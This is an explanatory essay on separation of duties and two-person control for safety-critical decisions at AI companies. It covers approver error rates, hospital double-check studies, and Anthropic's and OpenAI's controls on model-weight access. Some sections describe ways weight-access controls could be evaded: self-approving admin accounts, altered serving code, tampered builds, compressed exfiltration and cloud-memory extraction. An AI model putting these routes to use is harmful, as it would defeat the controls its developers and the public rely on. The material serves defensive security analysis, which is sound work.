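# Separation of duties for safety-critical decisions inside AI companies

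## What separation of duties means, and which decisions AI companies make

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person or team can complete it alone. Accountants have long used it against fraud, and computer security adopted it from them. Companies that build the most capable AI models now make decisions that one careless or dishonest employee could turn into serious harm, for instance by copying a model to an outside server or switching off the filter that stops it from helping with a weapon. Separation of duties is an obvious candidate for governing those decisions.

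The full version of separation of duties divides a task into five duties, each done by a different person: proposing the action, authorising it, carrying it out, holding the asset, and checking the record afterwards. When a company pays a supplier's invoice, for example, a department asks for the payment, a manager approves it, a clerk sends it, the treasurer controls the bank account, and a bookkeeper compares the bank statement with the approved invoices. A manager who invents a supplier can approve the payment but cannot send it. If a clerk pays a friend, the bookkeeper should find a payment with no matching invoice.

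Under the *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies, managers are to separate authority over an operation, custody of the resources it involves, and accounting for it. An agency with too few staff to do this must design another control. GAO notes that separation makes it harder for a manager to override controls, but that two or more employees acting together can still defeat it.

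Dual control, or the two-person rule, is narrower than separation of duties. It requires two authorised people to act before a given action can happen, and two engineers with the same job and the same boss can satisfy it. A firm can have either arrangement without the other. Two traders work under dual control if both must sign every trade, but if they also keep the books together, nobody else checks them. A clerk who pays bills alone works under separation of duties without dual control if someone unconnected to the clerk audits the ledger each month, though the auditor will find a theft only after the money has gone.

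A committee vote differs from separation of duties. If five people decide by majority, three can approve an action over the objection of the only member who understood the danger. If all five heard the same presentation from the proposer, they are also likely to make the same mistake. An independent approver does not share the proposer's information, incentives or manager, and a committee can easily have no such member.

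Advice is weaker still, because an action can go ahead over the adviser's objection. An approver is a person, body or system whose consent an action needs. If a safety team recommends delaying a model's release, but the chief executive may release it anyway, then the chief executive is the only approver. The recommendation may still do some good, since overruling a written warning is uncomfortable and leaves a record. But under separation of duties, the model could not be released if the team refused.

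### How the idea reached computer security

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder, set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. They credited the point to their colleague Roger Needham, who made it in 1973. Once the lock is shut, different people, organisations or programs can hold the two keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people give the correct command.

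Accident comes first in that list, and deception second. The second key-holder is there to catch the mistakes of an honest colleague who has misread a test result or been fooled by an outsider, as much as to stop a thief. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Without it, requiring two keys gives little protection, because an attacker will look for the maintenance account that opens the same files with one key.

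David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version of separation of duties into computing in 1987. Military research on computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry more about false or unauthorised changes to their data. They wanted staff to change important data only through certified procedures, and nobody who certifies a procedure to be able to run it. Security specialists held a workshop that October to respond to their paper. Its sponsors included the US National Computer Security Center, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The rule applies fairly easily to AI companies. An engineer who certifies that a new misuse filter works should not also be able to install it.

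NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, now lists the two ideas as separate entries in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under "separation of duties", an organisation documents which duties need separating and sets its system permissions to match. For example, people who administer access should not also administer the audit functions, since they could then grant improper access and erase the evidence. Under "dual authorization", two authorised people must approve a command before it runs. NIST intends this to protect against insiders who might misuse their legitimate access. It advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, to make collusion harder, and to weigh the danger of waiting for a second person when public safety needs an immediate response. The catalogue also includes dual authorisation for destroying backups and wiping storage media, both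 of which are hard to undo.

NIST's standard leaves the lists of duties and commands blank for each organisation to fill in. A company can therefore adopt it word for word and still let one person take its most dangerous action alone.

### Barings Bank

The collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, shows what can happen when one person holds duties that should be separate. Nick Leeson headed its futures subsidiary in Singapore from 1992. He was authorised to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which should have carried little risk, but he also made large unauthorised bets on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds. Leeson controlled both the front office, which trades, and the back office, which settles and records the trades. He could therefore alter the number and details of his own transactions, according to the Reserve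 Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). He hid the losses in a secret account numbered 88888, The Independent reported.

Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, gave Parliament the figures in July 1995 (Hansard, 1995). The hidden loss had passed £20 million by the end of 1993, £200 million by the end of 1994, and reached £827 million by the collapse in late February 1995. Closing out the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million, while the Barings group's recorded capital was about £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought that Barings might have survived if somebody had discovered the true position at the end of 1994, two months before the collapse.

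Leeson proposed the trades, carried them out and kept the record of them. Authority and money stayed in London, so Barings formally had some separation, but the people who held the money relied on information from Singapore. They sent funds without independently checking the requests, and generally believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million in collateral. Approvers who see only the proposer's figures add very little protection, however senior they are.

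Barings was also warned in 1994, when its internal auditors recommended that Leeson stop running the back office, but the bank failed to act. The auditors themselves were ambivalent. In passages that The Independent quoted, they noted the lack of senior back-office staff and worried that losing Leeson to a competitor would erode the subsidiary's profits. The outside auditor in Singapore, Coopers & Lybrand, judged the controls satisfactory.

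A separate back office alone might not have saved the bank. The official inquiry blamed an almost total failure of risk controls and confused lines of management, and it could not establish whether Leeson had acted alone. An accomplice in settlement might also have hidden the trades. But a settlement manager who did not report to Leeson would have had the records of account 88888 and a reason to ask whose trades they were.

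### The path of a frontier model

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. To train such a model, a company runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the network responds well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and, with enough hardware, can run it without repeating the training.

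During and after training, staff run safety evaluations, which test whether the model has dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, or behaves dangerously, such as by deceiving its users. The company then adds safeguards to limit harm. These may include a classifier that blocks requests for misuse, a rule in the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation), a monitor that watches what the model does, or a usage limit. Use of the model by the company's own staff is called internal deployment. It often begins before any customer has access, and some models are never released. Release usually means that customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers, though some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Engineers keep adjusting the safeguards for as long as the model is in use.

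Most large developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that studies and tests frontier models, compares the twelve frameworks that were public in March 2025. Eleven covered the security of model weights, ten dealt with accountability, which METR describes as "intentions" to put internal and external oversight in place, and eight set conditions for halting a deployment. Such conditions specify what must be true before a model goes ahead, but not who can declare that they have been met or whether one person can do so alone.

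Four decisions on the path matter most. One is who may read or copy the weights, a question that comes up again whenever a researcher or a new server needs them. A mistaken approval is close to irreversible. Saltzer and Schroeder considered systems that record a breach instead of preventing it, and gave the example of a tactical plan, which commanders can replace if they know the enemy has seen it. A company has no such remedy for leaked weights, because the thief keeps a working model and can train away its built-in refusals.

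Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed "two-party control" in *Frontier Model Security* (2023) for all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It compared this to a vault that two people open with two keys. Nobody would have standing access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic was still putting this into practice when it published the proposal. This is dual control by the definitions above, and the second person could be a coworker with the same manager and deadline.

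A company must also decide who signs off a safety evaluation. Whoever signs off declares that the tests were adequate and that the results mean what they seem to mean. Schuett points out that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. If testers miss one, the error also undermines later decisions, because the people who choose the safeguards and approve the release rely on the evaluators' report, much as Barings' managers in London relied on the figures sent from Singapore.

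Someone then decides whether to approve the model for use inside or outside the company. According to Schuett, errors here are serious because developers find it difficult to prevent a deployed model from causing harm, and because frontier models can proliferate rapidly. A company can shut down an online service quickly, but it cannot reverse what users have already done with the model or recall published weights. Approval for internal use exposes fewer people, but it may give a poorly understood model access to the company's source code, its security systems and the weights themselves. A mistaken refusal also harms the company, immediately, by delaying research and reducing sales.

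Weakening a safeguard is the easiest of the four decisions to overlook. An engineer might raise the score at which a classifier blocks a request, delete a line from the system prompt or exempt a customer from monitoring. The edit may take only a minute and have a good reason, since safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. But the approvers approved the model with the old safeguard in place, so an edit made without them can undo the basis of their decision. Tightening a safeguard or shutting down a model is different, because NIST's caution about emergencies applies and requiring a second person's approval could itself do harm.

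Anthropic and OpenAI assign parts of this work to specific officers or bodies. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) carries out the safety framework and approves decisions together with the chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is outside Anthropic's management, elects some of the company's directors and reviews its risk reports. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends which safeguards a model needs but does not approve them. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, oversees safety decisions.

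## How much protection a second approver adds

Suppose a company is about to release a model with a serious flaw, and its only approver has a 20% chance of missing it. If the company adds a second approver of equal skill, and either can block the release, the flaw gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, the second approver reduces the chance that the flaw gets through from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

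In practice, colleagues' errors are usually related. Both approvers may have read the same evaluation report, and if the evaluators never tested for the dangerous ability, neither approver will find it there. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy. The simplest way to calculate their effect is the beta-factor model. In the basic form that PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes, all components in a group fail together when the common cause occurs, and the model ignores separate failures that happen to coincide. Two approvers can also miss a flaw for separate reasons, so the calculation below includes those failures.

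Let β be the share of each approver's misses that have a common cause. The common cause occurs with probability βm, and both approvers then miss the flaw. Each approver also misses flaws for individual reasons, with probability (1−β)m, and the chance that both do so on the same proposal is that number squared. Adding the two gives, to a close approximation:

P(both miss) = βm + ((1−β)m)²

With m = 0.2, the result is 0.04 when β is 0, as before. When β is 0.5 it is 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11, and when β is 0.9 it is about 0.18, hardly better than one approver.

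The first term, βm, does not shrink as the company adds approvers. At β = 0.5, a third approver lowers the joint miss rate only from 0.11 to 0.101, and a hundred approvers would leave it at 0.10. If the company keeps two approvers but gives the second one different information, so that β falls to 0.25, the rate drops to about 0.07.

Each added approver also blocks some sound proposals. If each approver independently blocks 10% of sound proposals, the probability that both approve a sound proposal is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Two approvers therefore block 19% of sound proposals, almost twice as many as one.

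### Weighing the gain against the cost

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of proposals have a serious flaw, and that approving one does 10,000 units of harm to the company and everyone else. Blocking a sound proposal does 100 units of harm, and each wait for the second approver does 5.

Sound proposals make up 98% of the total, and the second approver wrongly blocks another 9% of them. At a loss of 100 per wrongful block, the average loss is 0.98 × 0.09 × 100 = 8.8 per proposal. Delay raises this to about 13.8. The second approver reduces the average loss from missed flaws by the flaw rate (0.02) times the fall in the miss rate times 10,000, the loss per missed flaw.

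| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Both approvers miss | Saving per proposal | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 32 | +18.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 18 | +4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 3.9 | −9.9 |

With these stakes, the second approver does more harm than good once β passes about 0.63. The calculation slightly overstates the loss from adding a similar approver, because colleagues who overlook the same flaws may also raise the same needless objections, and then the second one blocks fewer additional sound proposals. If 90% of wrong blocks also had a common cause, the loss would fall to about 6, which is still more than the 3.9 saved.

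A second approver is easier to justify when the potential loss is larger. At β = 0.9, the second approver breaks even when a missed flaw causes a loss of about 35,000, and saves about 3,900 per proposal when the loss is 10 million. Almost any second approver would therefore break even or better for catastrophic risks, so a company would learn more by comparing that approver with other uses of the same effort, such as new tests from a different team.

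### Requiring everyone to agree, or only one

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how individual errors combine under different organisational structures. It compares two extremes, which it calls hierarchy and polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer accepts it. In a polyarchy, one acceptance is enough, so a project that one reviewer rejects can go to another, much as an inventor whom one firm turns away can go to a competitor.

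*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) gives the formulas for two reviewers. If each accepts a project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability p(2−p). With the error rates used above, each reviewer accepts 90% of sound projects and 20% of flawed ones. The hierarchy accepts 81% of the sound projects and 4% of the flawed ones, while the polyarchy accepts 99% of the sound projects and 36% of the flawed ones.

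A company can create a polyarchy by accident. If one manager refuses an engineer's request and the engineer can ask another, the company has two approvers but lets through more flawed requests than it would with one.

Sah and Stiglitz compare the two structures by looking at the projects on which the reviewers disagree. Both structures accept a project that both reviewers like and reject one that neither likes, so only the split decisions matter. If the projects that split the reviewers would lose money on average, the organisation should require both to approve. In the example above, with independent errors, accepting proposals that only one reviewer approved would bring an expected loss of 64 per proposal from the flawed ones and an expected gain of about 17.6 from the sound ones, so requiring both approvals is better. A second review is worth more when bad projects are more common, or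 when their losses are larger relative to the gains from good ones.

Sah and Stiglitz also show that an organisation with enough suitably arranged reviewers could screen projects perfectly, and that only the cost prevents it. This result depends on the reviewers' errors being independent. A flaw that no reviewer can see will pass however the organisation arranges them.

Committees fall between the extremes. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz work out the best committee size and level of consensus by weighing both kinds of error against the cost of evaluation. A majority vote can reduce both errors. Five independent reviewers with the error rates above would approve about 6% of flawed proposals by majority and wrongly block about 1% of sound ones. Two reviewers with vetoes would approve fewer flawed proposals, 4%, but block 19% of sound ones. The committee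 takes five people's time, though, and if half of each reviewer's misses have a common cause, the committee and the pair would both approve about 11% of flawed proposals.

All of these calculations hold m fixed, but a reviewer may behave differently when someone else will check too. In the 1985 draft of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz let reviewers choose how good a project must look before they accept it. Reviewers in a hierarchy set a lower bar than those in a polyarchy, because a bad project must also get past somebody else. This is a sensible choice, since the lower bar saves good projects. But it means that a company that squares a sole approver's miss rate will overestimate how much protection two approvers provide.

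The draft also treats requiring every approver to accept a proposal as equivalent to letting any approver veto it, provided coordination takes no time or effort. But if an approver is on holiday or too busy to read the proposal, it waits under the first rule and goes through under the second. A company that wants two approvers for dangerous actions should therefore require both to say yes.

### Evidence from hospitals

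Hospitals have used second checkers for decades, and many require two nurses to check certain drugs before one of them gives the drugs to a patient. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, sent observers to nine wards of an Australian children's hospital, where they watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and recorded how each check took place. A reviewer who did not know which doses had a second check then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

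Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of the checks (1.0%) were independent. Another 92.5% were "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that might influence the other. The remaining 6.5% were incomplete or not done.

Where policy required a double-check, there was no significant association between checking and errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 would mean no difference, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21. That interval includes a useful reduction in errors, so the result does not prove that primed checks are worthless. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well those work.

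Double-checks were optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses asked for one 416 times. Errors were less likely in the doses they had checked (odds ratio 0.71, confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95) and less severe. This may be because a nurse who asks for a check has a real doubt and wants an answer, or because careful nurses ask more often and make fewer errors anyway. The confidence intervals for voluntary and compulsory checks overlap, so the study does not establish that voluntary checks work better.

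The cost was easier to measure. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work for every 1,000 doses.

A primed check is an everyday example of the β problem. If the first nurse misreads the chart and tells the second nurse the result, the second starts from the same error. An approver at an AI company is in a similar position if the project lead explains why the model is safe before the approver sees any test results.

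Earlier research is mixed, largely because much of it is weak. Koyama and colleagues reviewed thirteen studies of double-checking and rated only three good. Of the two good studies that compared error rates, one found significantly fewer errors with double-checking and the other found no clear effect. Only three of the thirteen reported whether checks were independent or primed. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) agreed that good studies were lacking but argued that this was no reason to abandon judicious use of independent checks.

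The most encouraging evidence for independence comes from one of the good studies, a simulation. Researchers gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and planted two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Among pairs who had to double-check, 33% caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% of those using a single check. For the wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. Nurses found both errors more often when their double-checks were independent than when they were primed. But the sample was small, and the double-checking group gave insulin while the single-checking group gave a sedative. Nurses may simply be more careful with insulin.

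Nurses also tend to skip the hardest part of a check. In an observational study of 2,000 doses at a children's hospital, they double-checked most steps at least 90% of the time, but the dose calculation only 30% of the time. In a more recent simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a proper double-check. A signature does not show which steps a nurse skipped, and *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that a completed record does not mean the second nurse checked independently. The review lists frequent interruptions and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to double-checking.

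AI companies approve frontier models far less often than hospitals give children medicine, and the approver may have days rather than minutes. We can therefore infer little from the hospital evidence about how large the benefit would be at an AI company. It does show that people can follow a two-signature rule almost every time while hardly ever checking independently.

### When extra checkers make each one slacker

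After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding them could make the sites less secure. His argument, quoted at length in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, describes three dangers. An added component can bring down all the others, as when one aircraft engine explodes and destroys the rest. Backup people, unlike backup machines, are aware of one another, so they may do less because they expect someone else to make up for it, which Sagan calls social shirking. People who feel protected may also take more risks.

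*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn's (2004) reply to Sagan, describes a simple model Sagan used to illustrate shirking. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, two guards stop 84% of attacks, three stop 83%, five stop 56%, and six stop none because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero.

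The same thing can happen to approvers. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, if both approvers relax, so that each misses 34% of flaws instead of 20%, the pair does no better than one attentive approver. The second approval would still delay decisions, and the company's records would show two signatures.

Sagan used the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to show how a backup can encourage risk. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the booster rockets, and engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, feared that cold weather would stop the first from sealing properly. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. They treated it as independent protection, but the cold had stiffened both rings and could stop either from sealing. Other accounts blame pressure to launch, or a culture at NASA that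 had come to accept known risks, and these explanations are compatible with Sagan's.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes another case, the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Switches had apparently been installed upside down. Norman, who writes about design, suspects that there were so many reviewers that none looked hard enough. This is a guess, and the reviewers may instead have relied on the same faulty information. A smaller group would discourage shirking but would not correct bad information, so the remedy depends on the cause. Norman also adds to Sagan's list the danger that dedicated workers will defeat a control that gets in the way of their work, for example by propping open a locked door.

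Sagan's warning is plausible, but it depends heavily on figures he assumed, as Bunn shows. If each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 5% of its current value, instead of by a fixed 15 percentage points, total effectiveness rises quickly to almost 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards. Bunn also argues that a larger force may fight harder because its members expect to win, and that it has enough people to apply a two-person rule to critical tasks. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) likewise thought the dangers of redundancy had been exaggerated. A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported Sagan on common failures and shirking, but not on risk-taking as a separate cause of backfiring. The simulation was built on Sagan's hypotheses, so it is not field evidence for them.

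Adding an approver can also avoid a risk that comes with adding a guard. Guards have access to what they protect, and some steal it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. An approver who can only say yes or no does not add this risk, but one who also gets a copy of the asset or the power to act alone does.

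Bunn's proposal for settling the argument would suit AI companies well. Nuclear sites already hold exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, and Bunn suggested using these to measure how guards perform in groups of different sizes. An AI company could send its approvers proposals with planted flaws and count how often each approver missed the flaws and how often both did. It could then estimate m and β, though approvers who know they are being tested will probably try harder than usual.

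### When to require several parties

Requiring several parties to approve every decision would take a lot of staff time and would probably make people less careful. Five features of a decision indicate whether the requirement is worthwhile.

Severity matters most in deciding whether to require a second approver, because the expected harm prevented rises in proportion to the severity of the loss, while the harm from delay and wrong refusals stays the same. A company can use this criterion with only rough estimates. If the worst plausible outcome is thousands of times worse than a few days' delay, requiring a second approver can be the right decision even when the company's probability estimates are badly wrong.

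The less reversible a decision is, the more of that loss remains after the company tries to repair the damage. Suppose the company in the worked example could undo nine tenths of the harm from a bad approval. The loss would drop from 10,000 to 1,000, and even a fully independent second approver would save only 3.2 per proposal at a cost of 13.8. The company would do better to let one person decide and invest in noticing and reversing mistakes.

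A company can correct an error later only if it notices the error in time. Some errors stay hidden while they could still be reversed. Barings could have closed Leeson's positions at a much smaller loss in 1993 if anyone in London had known about them. The company can still catch an error after approval if it sets off an obvious alarm within an hour, but approval may be the only chance to catch a silent one. Approvers also get no feedback on silent errors, so neither they nor their employer can learn how many they miss.

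A second approver is more valuable when the proposer has a conflict of interest, because flawed proposals are then more likely. If the flaw rate in the example rises from 2% to 6%, the saving at β = 0.5 triples to 54. But a proposer who wants a particular answer may also select the evidence, and if that raises β to 0.9, the saving is only 11.8, less than the cost of 13.5. The company therefore needs an approver who can get information without going through the proposer. A second approver also adds less protection if approvers collude with the proposer or AI reviewers share the same blind spots.

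How often a decision arises affects how carefully approvers review it. Someone who sees one request a month can study it, but someone who sees fifty a day will start to approve them by habit, which will raise both m and β. Frequency does not otherwise change the calculation for a single proposal, since savings and costs both multiply with the number of decisions.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, an Italian survey of 89 units, provides only weak evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation were much more likely to report frequent errors than units that double-checked every drug. But units that did no double-checks did not report significantly more errors than those that checked every drug, so the pattern is hard to explain as an effect of checking. The units also reported their own errors, and more vigilant units may have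 noticed more.

For decisions that are both frequent and dangerous, two people can agree in advance on a narrow rule for what is permitted and have software enforce it. They then need to review only exceptions and changes to the rule, while someone else audits a sample of the routine cases.

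## Access to model weights

Anthropic and OpenAI both report using a form of dual control over model weights, which security engineers call multi-party authorisation. An employee who wants to access the weights needs the consent of at least one other person. The fullest version has several steps, which protect against different kinds of theft.

### From request to expiry

The company first removes standing access, so that no employee's account can ordinarily open the weights. An attacker who steals a researcher's password can then request the weights but cannot read them. Much research can go on without direct access. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that do not expose the weights, according to plans it keeps with the version history of its safety framework (Anthropic 2026). A researcher who wants a model's answers to a thousand test questions can send the questions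 to a server that runs the model and get back only the answers.

An engineer may need direct access to the weights, perhaps because a training run has corrupted some of the numbers. The engineer files a request with a reason and confirms it with a hardware security key, a small device that proves the requester has it in hand. A criminal who stole the engineer's password through a fake website would not have the key. But the key is not enough, because malicious software on the engineer's laptop could wait for the engineer to use it and then make its own requests.

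Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, describes a system in which a colleague must approve an engineer's request for access at the time it is made. If a manager instead approves a list of names every January, a thief who takes over one of those accounts in June needs no further approval. A colleague who receives a request at an odd hour can phone the engineer and ask about it.

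If the colleague agrees, the system grants the narrowest permission needed, such as reading one model's files from one machine, and withdraws it after a set time. Without automatic expiry, old grants would accumulate until the company had standing access again. The system also logs who asked, who agreed and what the engineer did next. When few people have access at any moment, security staff have less activity to watch, which Anthropic counts as a benefit.

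Under this procedure, the engineer proposes and carries out the action, the colleague authorises it, and the system holds the weights. A third person should check the log. Otherwise, the company has dual control but not full separation of duties. Anthropic's October 2024 plans included manual checks on access to the weights, automatic alerts, and decoys such as fake model weights, which no honest employee has a reason to open.

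The approving colleague's judgement is probably the weakest part of the procedure. The requester writes the reason, so a colleague who reads nothing else may be swayed by it, like a nurse who is told the dose before checking it. An approver who can also see the failed training run, the size of the files and the machine that will receive them can judge whether the reason fits the request. For example, debugging does not normally require copying the full weights to a new server.

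### Closing the other routes

A colleague's refusal protects the weights only if the engineer has no other way to reach them. Servers must load the weights to answer customers' questions, so an engineer who cannot get permission to open the files could add a few lines to a program that already opens them and have it send a copy elsewhere. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, the company has to check access by programs as well as by people.

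Code review addresses this route by requiring another engineer to read a change before it takes effect. Anthropic reports that it requires additional reviews for some changes to the code around model weights and security systems, and that particular teams are responsible for the most critical parts. Engineers must also sign their changes cryptographically, so nobody can submit one in another person's name. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

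Reviewers read source code, but servers run the program that a build system makes from it. An attacker who tampers with the build system can turn harmless source code into a program that steals the weights. In a signed build, the system attaches a cryptographic signature that ties the program to the reviewed source, and the servers run only signed programs. Anthropic uses SLSA, a published framework for this purpose, and in 2023 described the aim as a chain of custody that would let people trace a deployed model back to the company that developed it.

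The company can also limit how fast data leaves the secure systems. Anthropic calls these limits egress bandwidth controls and considers them more unusual than its other measures because they rely on the large size of the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry them out in about 13 minutes, perhaps before anyone has read the first alert. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes more than nine days. A thief could shrink the files by storing each number less precisely, which would make the model somewhat worse, but even at a quarter of the size the transfer would take more than two days.

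The limit on how fast data can leave the network also applies to people with permission, so it still helps if the requester and the approver are both dishonest. It does not stop someone from carrying out a disk. The company also needs a fast route for moving weights to new servers and to partners. A thief will try to use that route, so opening it should require two people. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary, expected to tighten them, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

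### Who controls the approval system

Somebody has to administer the system that handles the requests. An administrator who can add approvers could create a second account and use it to approve their own requests. One who can change the settings could extend a one-hour grant to a year, or switch off the second approval during an outage and leave it off. Anyone who can do any of these things alone has sole control of the weights, whatever procedure everyone else has to follow.

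The remedy is to put the approval system under the same rule as the weights. Two people should have to approve any change to its settings, and a separate team should keep the logs where the administrators cannot erase them. Anthropic's October 2024 plans would help with the two-person requirement. They require engineers to define new production infrastructure in code and the security team to review infrastructure changes, so that someone else can read a new setting before it takes effect.

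Most companies also keep an emergency account in case the approval system fails. They cannot easily do without it, but they can divide its password between two people and set an alarm that goes off whenever the account is used. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. The report does not state how many exceptions there were or who could grant them, and either fact would reveal more about the strength of the control than the description of the normal procedure does. Two administrators who both answer to the chief executive may grant an exception just because the chief executive asked.

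### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published the fuller account, a 2025 report that describes the two-party control it proposed in 2023 as part of a working system with more than 100 security controls. At the time of the report, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security or closely related roles. Outside experts had audited the early design and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also hires specialists to attack its systems.

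OpenAI gives less detail than Anthropic. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists "multi-party approval," multi-factor authentication, and detailed logging as examples of access controls for unreleased weights. OpenAI also encrypts the weights, screens its staff, monitors for unusual activity, and by default restricts outgoing data from the environments where models run. But it does not specify how many people must approve, who they are, or whether they approve each request or only a person's general right of access, so "multi-party approval" could describe either Anthropic's procedure or two managers signing a list once a year.

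These are the companies' own descriptions, and neither document includes figures that would show how carefully approvers work. The hospital studies found that even a complete record of approvals does not show this. An AI company could publish such figures without helping attackers much: the share of requests that approvers refuse, the median time they spend on each request, and how many planted requests they catch.

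### Which insiders the protection covers

A company also has to decide which thieves to guard against. A 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. The third covers insider threats as well as cybercrime syndicates. Anthropic cites the report as guidance for its own standard but treats insiders differently.

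Anthropic adopted that standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including those by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and employees. On 14 May 2025, shortly before putting the standard into effect, Anthropic narrowed the requirement's coverage of employees. The framework had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version, which Anthropic called a minor revision, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders.

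"Sophisticated" here refers to access, not skill. An insider is sophisticated if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access, and basic otherwise. The standard therefore excludes exactly the people who can use the two-party procedure. They still need a key, a reason and a colleague's consent, but Anthropic does not have to show that these measures would stop one of them who was determined to steal the weights.

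Anthropic excluded some attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would add little to what a state programme targeting the company could already do. This is a fair reason to exclude a spy working for a government with its own weapons laboratories, but a poor one to exclude an employee without such backing who might sell the weights to a terrorist group. The better defence is that controls against trusted staff are hard to build, and that promising protection the company did not have would have been worse. When it introduced ASL-3, Anthropic named protection against more sophisticated insiders as an area for improvement.

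The exclusion does not cover a criminal gang that takes over a trusted engineer's account. The gang is an outside attacker, so the standard still requires Anthropic to protect against it. Two-party control is well suited to this case because the engineer and the approving colleague are both honest, and either may notice a request that the engineer never made. Anthropic says the control is meant to make the compromise of one account less likely to expose the weights.

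### Weights on other companies' machines

Anthropic sells access to Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights run in those companies' data centres. Later in 2025, critics argued that this arrangement breached Anthropic's own standard, which covers corporate espionage teams, because all three providers compete with Anthropic in AI. They said such a team at a provider, with an executive's backing, could get unlimited physical access to a machine running Claude and extract the weights from its memory. Anthropic could avoid the breach only by counting the providers' staff as its own "insiders", which the critics thought an unnatural use of the word.

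A senior Anthropic security official replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections wherever its models ran, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. The official could not discuss particular partners. Another employee replied that the May 2025 revision had put this kind of attack out of scope, because "insiders" naturally includes anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. The employee also doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft.

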